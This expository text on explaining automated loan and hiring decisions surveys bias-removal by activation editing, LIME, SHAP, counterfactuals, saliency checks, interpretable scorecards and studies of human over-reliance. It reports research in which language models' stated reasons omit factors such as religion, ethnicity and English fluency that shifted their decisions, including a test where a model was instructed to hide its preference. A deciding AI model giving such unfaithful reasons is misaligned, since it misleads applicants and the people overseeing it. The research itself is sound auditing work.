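Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by editing the models' activations. They found a direction for race much as Lindsey had found one for "bread". They averaged a model's activations over invented scenarios with white-sounding names, subtracted the average for scenarios with Black-sounding names, and rescaled the difference. They found a direction for gender the same way.

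Any set of activations then has a reading for race, calculated like the earlier readings for "recent move" and "guarantor". Suppose the average reading is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, so the midpoint is 1. The edit moves every reading to that midpoint:

new activations = old activations − (reading − midpoint) × direction

If a candidate's reading is 2.6, the edit subtracts 1.6 times the direction. The new reading is 1, the same as everyone else's, and anything in the activations unrelated to the direction doesn't change. The researchers made this edit at every layer and every position in the text.

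In the realistic settings, the edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point, and always below 2.5 points when averaged over the four instructions. Under one instruction, though, a Gemma model with 12 billion weights still favoured women by 5.4 points. The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though its directions came from names and other explicit signals in unrelated text. This suggests that the college names activated something connected with race in the models, which their reasoning left out.

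The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. It also raised that Gemma model's acceptance rate from 53.5 per cent to 67 per cent when the prompt included Meta's details. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole explanation. Before the edit, the model accepted only about 59 per cent of candidates with Black-sounding names, the group it favoured, so raising everyone to that rate would not have produced 67 per cent.

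Even a lender with access to its model's activations must first know which influences to remove, and the van driver's lender might never have thought of her address as one.

### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models leave out of their explanations. They tested seven models on decisions about job, loan and university applicants. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested factors that might influence a decision, without seeing any of the decisions. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with more of a given factor and one with less or none. The model under test then judged both versions and gave its reasoning.

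The researchers call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

- **It shifts decisions.** The factor changes more decisions in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- **The model rarely cites it.** Among the pairs where the decision changed, the model gives the factor as a reason in no more than 30 per cent.

Under the paper's definition, a model cites a fact from the application only if it uses the fact as a reason or explicitly dismisses it as one. Repeating the fact isn't enough. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift in decisions. The shift isn't necessarily unfair, since a lender might have a good reason to prefer some unmentioned factor.

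The table shows the unmentioned factors they found in hiring and lending. The figures are differences in acceptance rates.

| Favoured version | Hiring | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 of 7 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 of 7 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Black or other minority applicant | 5 of 7 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points | 2 of 7 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | None found | Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 points |
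| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, 4.0 points | None found |
| Better English | None found | 3 of 7 models, 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | None found | 2 of 7 models, 3.3 to 4.4 points |

A factor can influence decisions even when the result is "none found". In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the model cited it in 79 per cent of its responses. Models can therefore acknowledge a factor in one task and leave it out in another.

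The result for English matters to anyone who writes to a lender in a second language. In one pair of applications, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to cover legal expenses. A Gemma model approved her when her English was flawless and refused her when it contained frequent mistakes. Both explanations mentioned her low credit score, but it appeared as the deciding factor only in the refusal. If she had received that explanation, she might have spent months improving her credit score when correcting her grammar could have been enough.

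### A sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4 gave similarly inconsistent reasons in a loan case where the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanation for refusing one version was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor.

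The change in one such pair could be random, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested 2,500 pairs. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the pairs where its decision changed.

To check whether chance could explain such a difference, they used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with two identical decisions. The following counts are invented to match the reported result. Suppose Claude approves only the minority-religion version in 222 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 130. The difference is 92 pairs, or 3.7 per cent of 2,500. If religion made no difference, the 352 changed decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

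(222 − 130)² ÷ (222 + 130) = 8,464 ÷ 352 ≈ 24

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in a million tests. The researchers tested many factors, and some would pass an ordinary test by luck. They therefore divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of factors tested for each model, lowering it to between 0.03 and 0.16 per cent.

If random changes are equally likely in both directions, about 130 of the 222 applicants approved only under the minority religion were approved by chance. The researchers ran each version only once, so nobody can tell which applicants those were.

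The counts also show a weakness in the 30 per cent rule. On the same assumption, religion accounts for about 92 of the 352 changed decisions. A fully honest model that cited religion only in those cases would do so 26 per cent of the time, and the researchers would still class it as leaving religion out. Claude cited religion 12.4 per cent of the time, about half that rate, so it leaves religion out less often than it first appears. For other factors, the citation rates are too low for this weakness to matter much. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of the loan pairs where its decision changed, although minority applicants had a 6-point advantage.

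In one of those pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564 and asked to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude refused the loan, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. The suspicion is reasonable, so the refusal looks sound when read alone.

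### How much the models left out

The loan applications were synthetic, which may be why they included a janitor earning $156,564. The effects might be larger or smaller for real applicants.

The paired versions also sometimes differed in unintended ways. To test formal tone, Arcuschin and colleagues used an application for a $73,937 holiday loan. In the casual version, the applicant wanted to relax and have a great time. In the formal version, he wanted his family to recharge and create lasting memories. A Gemma model approved only the formal version, but it may have been responding to the mention of family rather than the tone. The researchers had another model check for such problems, and it removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors but did not catch the problem in this pair.

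To test the search, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The search detected 34 of 40 hidden preferences. It also correctly did not flag any of the 40 cases in which they told the model to state its preference openly.

Many of the factors the researchers suspected of influencing decisions appeared in the models' reasoning. In lending, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 152 possible factors. They set aside 68 because Claude routinely cited them, and another 59 because it cited them too often when its decision changed for them to count as unmentioned. A further 22 had no clear effect, which left only three that affected Claude's decisions and went unmentioned.

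Models did mention address in hiring decisions. Moving a candidate from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the models cited location in their reasoning in every pair where the decision changed. This is mildly encouraging for the van driver, but living abroad is a more obvious and more respectable reason to reject someone than living on a poor street.

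A model can mention a factor without being honest about it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models, so it had few unmentioned factors. In lending, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background did affect the decision, that statement would be worse than leaving the background out, but it would still count as a mention in the study.

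In this study, training a model to reason at length didn't make it disclose more of the factors behind its decisions. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base. In lending decisions, both cited about 97 per cent of the factors that had a clear effect, and each left out three factors. But in the tests with planted hints, reasoning models had sometimes disclosed much more than ordinary ones. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a planted hint is easier for a model to recognise and describe than a preference it absorbed in training.

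The effects are small for any one applicant. A shift of 3.7 points means that a sentence about religion changes the outcome, on balance, for about 37 applicants in every 1,000. For most refused applicants, this factor would have made no difference, although several small factors could add up. The size of the shifts is also uncertain, and 17 of the 52 reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero. These intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the method for calculating them doesn't use the pairing.

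In six of the models, the researchers found that every unmentioned gender effect favoured women and every unmentioned racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. They suggest that developers may have overcorrected when training models not to discriminate. They have no direct evidence for this, and testing it would require comparing a model before and after that training.

### Newer models, pay and real candidates

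All seven models date from 2025. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, score candidates for jobs in Japan. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and presented each under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. The advantage was clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three of the others, but not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

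Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the advantage, as expected, because the male and female versions were then identical. But real résumés contain other clues, as the experiment with colleges showed. Removing the names also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42 per cent of the applications.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models separately whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. The models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents in the industry where it was largest. The paper comes from a 2024 thesis and tests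 old models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, so its figures may not apply to current ones.

Gerszberg and colleagues also found that models were 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire a candidate when asked to explain their decisions.

These studies use edited résumés, but employers judge real candidates, who differ in many ways at once. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compared its own product with nine general language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers removed names and other personal details, then calculated what share of each group scored at or above a cut-off. The impact ratio is the lowest group's share divided by the highest group's share. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough warning level.

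Across racial groups, Eightfold's product had a ratio of 0.957. The general models ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, and only DeepSeek R1 was above 0.8. Eightfold's product was also better at predicting which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job. The company has an interest in these results, and the product's predictions would look more accurate if recruiters had seen its scores when they chose whom to interview.

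An impact ratio can't show what caused a difference, because the groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for. GPT-4o favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's test of paired résumés, for example, but in Eightfold's data it passed 65.9 per cent of Black candidates and 68.5 per cent of white ones. Both results can be right, because the first test compared identical résumés under different names and the second compared different people with their names removed.

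## Explanations computed from outside, and models simple enough to read

A lender that can't rely on its model's stated reasons can look for the reasons by experiment, using one of several standard procedures. These outside methods use only the model's inputs and outputs or its gradients (how steeply the output changes with each input). The model doesn't have to write anything, so the methods also work on the small networks that score loan applications.

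### Fitting a simple formula near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that only has to hold near one case. For the van driver, the software would make several thousand altered copies of her application and run the model on each. It would then look for the formula that best predicts the model's outputs, by making the total of this quantity over all the copies as small as possible:

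closeness to her application × (model's output − formula's output)²

The lender also limits the number of items in the formula so that a person can read it. The result might be

approval probability ≈ 0.12 + 0.002 × income − 0.01 × card debt + 0.50 if she lived in another district

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. This gives her a probability of about 0.11. Paying off all her debt would raise it to only 0.20, while a different address would raise it to 0.61, so the formula reveals the influence that the model's written reasons left out.

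For text, the software deletes words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The method has found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program got 94 per cent of unseen posts right, and that figure alone would not have revealed the fault LIME found. The program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

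A formula like this fits badly if the model's behaviour changes sharply close to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The altered copies are also generated at random, so two runs can produce different formulas. Ribeiro's group considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. A lender can at least run the method several times and check whether the same items rank highest.

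### Dividing the result among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which takes the difference between an applicant's result and the average result in a comparison group and divides it among the items in the application. SHAP does this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts.

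Suppose another applicant has a low income and a record of late payments, and the model gives him an approval probability of 0.10. To estimate the model's output from his income alone, the software keeps his income, fills in the payment records of people in the comparison group and averages the outputs. With one comparison group, the average is 0.50 when both his income and payment record are replaced, 0.40 when only his income is kept and 0.30 when only his payment record is kept.

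The effect of his income depends on which fact comes first. If income comes first, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. If it comes second, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10, a change of −0.20. SHAP takes the average, −0.15. The same calculation gives late payments −0.25, and the two shares add up to −0.40, the total change from 0.50 to 0.10.

For any number of items, the formula is

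φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of item i, n is the number of items, and v(S) is the average output when the model is given only the items in the set S. The sum covers every set S of the other items, and |S| is the number of items in S. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the items in which exactly the items in S come before item i. With two items, this proportion is always one half.

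Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies three conditions. First, the shares must add up to the gap. Second, an item missing from the input must get a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an item contributes at least as much as before, whichever other items are present, that item's share must not fall.

This result doesn't settle which comparison group to use. The table adds a second group for the same applicant and the same model.

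| Known about the applicant | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Low income only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Late payments only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Share for income** | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| **Share for late payments** | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the main reason is late payments in the first and income in the second. A lender using SHAP to choose the reasons for an adverse action notice, which American law requires, could list either one first.

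Both columns could come from a model that gives a probability of 0.80 to applicants with neither a low income nor late payments, 0.60 to those with one of these problems and 0.10 to those with both. In the first group, 60 per cent have low incomes, 40 per cent have late payments and a third have both. In the second group, 20 per cent have low incomes, 60 per cent have late payments and about 13 per cent have both. His income gets a larger share in the second group because low incomes are less common there. Fixing either problem alone would raise his probability to 0.60, but neither column shows this.

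Twenty items can form more than a million sets, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares from a sample. It also commonly assumes that the items are independent, so it may combine one person's age with another's work history and run the model on data for a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for thirty years.

### Searching for the nearest approval

A researcher or a language model chose the counterfactual changes in earlier sections, but software can also search for them automatically. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), such software usually looks for an input that is as similar as possible to the original but produces a different output. A loan applicant might then be told, "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher."

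A statement like this is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running it once. It describes the model's behaviour correctly even if nobody understands how the model works.

But "similar" has no obvious meaning when the items are so different. If the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.50, the applicant with two problems could get the loan by fixing either one. To decide which change is smaller, someone has to say how many dollars of income equal one late payment. Huang and Grote note that researchers dispute whether any sensible measure of similarity exists.

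Researchers also restrict the search to changes that people can make, which is reasonable if the goal is advice. But if the software treats the van driver's address as fixed, it can find only other changes, such as a much higher income, and she won't learn from it that her address mattered.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

A common way to explain an image network's output from outside is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the output. These maps often look convincing because they highlight, for example, a bird and not the branch it is sitting on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether the maps depend on the network at all.

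In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed essentially the same. The maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without a trained network.

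In the second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

Two simpler methods, the plain gradient and the basic version of GradCAM, passed both tests. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. With random weights, its maps still showed the outline of the bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A person viewing the maps might easily have missed the difference.

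Later work partly defended the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. It trained different networks to identify different objects in pictures containing more than one, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and passed the modified tests. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded when the weights were randomized.

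So the original failures don't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing a test is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them. Adebayo and colleagues designed the tests for explanation methods in general, so a lender could use one on LIME or SHAP. If card debt is still the top reason after the lender scrambles the model's weights, the lender should not send that reason to anyone.

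### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it making refusal less likely.

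The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of model and data. Disagreement was worse on German credit records, which have 20 items per applicant, than on criminal records with seven. It was worse still on news text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position. Some pairs did agree well, such as LIME and a version of SHAP, which ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

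Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient shows how the output would respond to a slightly higher income, while SHAP shows how much the applicant's current income contributes to the difference between her output and the average output. A rich applicant's income could have a large SHAP value and a gradient of almost zero, because a little more income would barely change the output.

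But practitioners had little idea how to choose between the methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. Those who chose a method often chose SHAP.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it. The lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But two methods that share a flaw can give the same wrong reason, so agreement doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

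### What a SHAP share can't reveal

Choosing a single method wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output, and which treat items separately when the model does. They proved that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these shares can't be relied on to beat random guessing at predicting how the model responds to a change in one item.

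An applicant's SHAP share for income doesn't tell her whether earning a little more would help. Suppose a model uses only income. The share is then her result minus the group's average, so if her approval probability is 0.10 and the average is 0.50, the share is −0.40. An engineer could alter the model, without changing her own probability, so that a little more income lowers the probability for people who earn about as much as she does instead of raising it. The engineer could then restore the average by adjusting how the model treats much richer people. Her share would still be −0.40, but the right advice to her would be the opposite.

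The proof generalises this trick by showing that any behaviour near the applicant can occur in some model alongside any share for an item. An item with a share of zero may therefore still affect the model's decision, and increasing an item with a positive share may not help the applicant.

A theorem about every possible model might not matter for the models people actually train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an item would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the item at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

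The result doesn't apply to models that are simple weighted sums, whose behaviour all these methods recover exactly. Even where the theorem does apply, SHAP's shares still correctly divide the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction, but it is a mistake to read them as advice about what to change.

For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the item many times and checking the model's output each time. In their example, a user asks whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten items moves the output by more than 1 per cent. As long as the output can't jump too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. This would take little computing with a small network that scores loan forms. A lender that used a language model and refused 1,000 applications a day would need 20 million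 runs a day. But if an applicant asks about one particular change, such as repaying $3,000, the lender needs only one run, or a few if the model is partly random.

A preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), identifies a different problem, which arises when items are closely related. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together in the lender's records. One training run might produce a model that relies more on income, and another might produce an equally accurate model that relies more on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore change when the lender retrains. To stay the same, it would have to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two items unranked relative to each other. The preprint includes a computer-checked proof and a template for disclosing the instability to users. The proof is relevant only where such equally good models exist, which is probably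 often the case in lending.

### Whether an explanation can show that a refusal was wrong

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to challenge the decision instead of changing her circumstances. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) asked whether outside methods would help her challenge it. They judge each decision by the lender's own standards. For example, the lender's policy may be to approve anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. A refusal can then be wrong because people with her figures repay at least that often and the model underestimated their chances. It can also be wrong because she herself would have repaid, regardless of how often people with her figures do.

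Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would slightly increase an applicant's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model's estimates are wrong for some applicants like her, but a corrected model might still refuse her.

A counterfactual has the same weakness. If the model would have approved her with $8,900 of card debt instead of $9,000, it gives opposite decisions to two almost identical applicants. One of those decisions may well be a mistake, and it could be the approval. But any lender with a cut-off will treat some near-identical applicants differently, even if its model is excellent.

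Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that these methods reveal only that there is an error somewhere nearby. They propose other evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision:

- **A wrong entry.** The file gives her seven months in her job when the true figure is seven years, and the model approves the corrected file.
- **A missing fact.** The model never saw something that would outweigh the rest, such as a guarantor.
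- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support would have approved her, so the refusal depended on which one the lender happened to use.

None of this evidence requires an explanation of how the model works. But the argument is meant to exclude objections to the lender's standards, and the van driver has one. Rerunning the model with a different address could show that her address influenced the decision, and she can object to that even if people on her street do repay less often.

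For the same reason, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in claiming that explanations computed after the fact can't support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning. This is a fair criticism of a LIME formula, which is a separate model that imitates the original, but a counterfactual is an observation of the original model itself.

Most counterfactuals are limited because the lender's software chooses them. Huang and Grote accept that a single counterfactual rarely gives an applicant grounds for a challenge, particularly when an error in the data caused the decision. They suggest letting applicants test a limited number of changes of their own. The van driver could then test a change to her address, even if the lender hadn't included it in the search.

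### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should use models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the lender could throw away the model and use the explanation.

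One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, software that American courts use to forecast whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race was important in the formula, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can approximate the scores of a program that doesn't.

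Her other examples are explanations that lack detail. For a photograph of a husky, the saliency map showing why it might be a husky looks almost the same as the map showing why it might be a flute. Someone who saw only the first map would think it explained the model's reasoning.

A points-based scorecard is a good example of a model that people can read. Here is an invented one, which approves anyone with at least 50 points:

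| Item | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt as a share of income | Over 20% | 10% to 20% | Under 10% | – |
| Time in present job | Under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | Over 5 years | – |
| Yearly income | Under $30,000 | $30,000 to $60,000 | Over $60,000 | – |
| Late payments in two years | Two or more | One | – | None |

The van driver owes about 22 per cent of her income and has been in her job for seven months, so she gets no points for either. Her income earns her 10 points and, assuming she has never paid late, she gets another 30. Her total is 40, and the lender refuses her. The scoring rules are the whole model, so they explain the decision completely. She can see that she would pass if she cut her card debt from $9,000 to $8,200 or stayed in her job another five months, and that her address had no effect.

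People have written scorecards by hand for about a century, but software can now learn them from data. One program that Rudin describes restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and makes the following total as small as possible:

(error on past cases) + λ × (number of items used)

As with sparse autoencoders, a larger λ favours a shorter description. The best scorecard is very hard to find, and Rudin acknowledges that building readable models takes more computing and expertise than training an ordinary network.

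A readable model can still be unfair. A scorecard could deduct 20 points for living in a poor district, though everyone would be able to see the deduction. A model also has to be short to be readable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of items, even if every weight is visible.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are in a table with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. She calls it a myth that a simpler model must be less accurate. Many researchers have instead assumed that a lender would lose accuracy by switching to a scorecard. Lundberg and Lee, for example, wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets.

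Her theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to that of the best one. Suppose the best network correctly predicts the outcome of 81.0 per cent of 10,000 past loans. Thousands of other models might score at least 80.5 per cent, and differences that small could easily depend on which loans were in the test. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read.

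A large set of good models doesn't guarantee a readable one, and Rudin presents the argument as a reason to look for one. Some of those good models would also have approved people the lender refuses, and Freiesleben and colleagues count this kind of conflict between models as grounds for reversing a decision.

Her practical evidence includes a comparison between COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items, and a list of rules produced by software. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from one Florida county, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Shorter models also reduce the risk of clerical mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least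 one mistake.

The most relevant evidence for lenders comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well as opaque ones on these data, and one of them won a prize. She helped build that model, so she isn't a neutral source, but the result shows that a readable model was possible where the organisers hadn't expected one.

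Bilodeau's experiments give her some indirect support. His group suspected that gradients worked better on tabular data than on images because networks trained on such data often learn fairly simple rules. If so, a lender might lose little by writing those rules down.

However, Rudin's evidence dates from 2018 and earlier, and developers have since produced new kinds of model for data in tables. Her results can't show how a scorecard would compare with these on a particular lender's records. Even a small difference could matter. If a scorecard were half a percentage point less accurate, a lender with a million applications would make 5,000 more mistakes, including refusing some people who would have repaid. But Rudin argues that people can find and correct errors in a model they understand. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance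 by at most 1 per cent, while understanding the results and then improving the data led to significant gains.

Each lender could settle the question for its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing them on loans left out of the training data. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Text and images

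A model simple enough to read is much harder to build when the input is a letter, a résumé or a photograph. A single word or pixel means little on its own, so the input has no ready-made columns to use in a scorecard.

For images, Rudin builds part of the explanation into the network. Her group trained networks to compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to identify the bird, so the comparisons are part of the computation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But an ordinary neural network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can read that computation.

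*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network designed to produce maps of how much each patch of a picture matters. When the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, the maps changed considerably, as they should.

No comparably readable version of a whole language model exists. The behaviours that researchers could follow in OpenAI's sparse networks were as simple as closing a quotation mark. A lender that wants a model to understand an applicant's letter therefore can't use a readable model instead.

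It can limit what the language model decides, though. The model could read the letter and bank statements and fill in four boxes for card debt, time in the job, income and late payments, and a scorecard could calculate the score from those entries. The applicant wouldn't be able to follow how the model read her letter, but she could check the four entries and correct any that were wrong. She would lose this protection if the lender added a fifth box in which the model rated her reliability from 1 to 10. Employers are more tempted to add a box like that, because much of what they want to know about a candidate, such as whether her experience suits the job, is a matter of judgement and can't be looked up in a résumé.

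## What people do with the explanations they are given

A scorecard explains a refusal completely, but that only helps if the people who read it notice when the refusal is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same estimates without the formula.

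People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than the others did, although copying it would have made their own estimates more accurate. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Anyone who had read the formula could have worked this out. Yet in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting the mistake than people who couldn't, and stayed closer to the model's estimate.

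The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the estimate if they hadn't been warned, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who had. The third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, also showed no difference.

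A loan officer could make the same kind of mistake with a scorecard. She could add up the van driver's points, get 40, agree with the refusal and never notice that the driver had spent ten years in a similar job before her present one.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Many earlier studies found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would have raised their scores, and the AI would have scored higher on its own.

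Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews (often chosen by LIME) or a short written argument for the logic questions.

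On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

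When an AI is usually right, an overall accuracy figure can hide the harm. Suppose an underwriter reviews 100 refusals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, she upholds 80 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, so she decides 77 cases correctly and rescues five applicants. If explanations raise those rates to 90 and 70 per cent, she decides 84 cases correctly but rescues only three applicants. The lender would count this as an improvement. (These figures are invented.)

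### The cost of checking

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer even when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a choice to save effort. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's explanation, or accept the answer without checking it. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, many people will accept the answer.

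They tested this idea on 731 people, mostly by having them find the way out of mazes. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was the path to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

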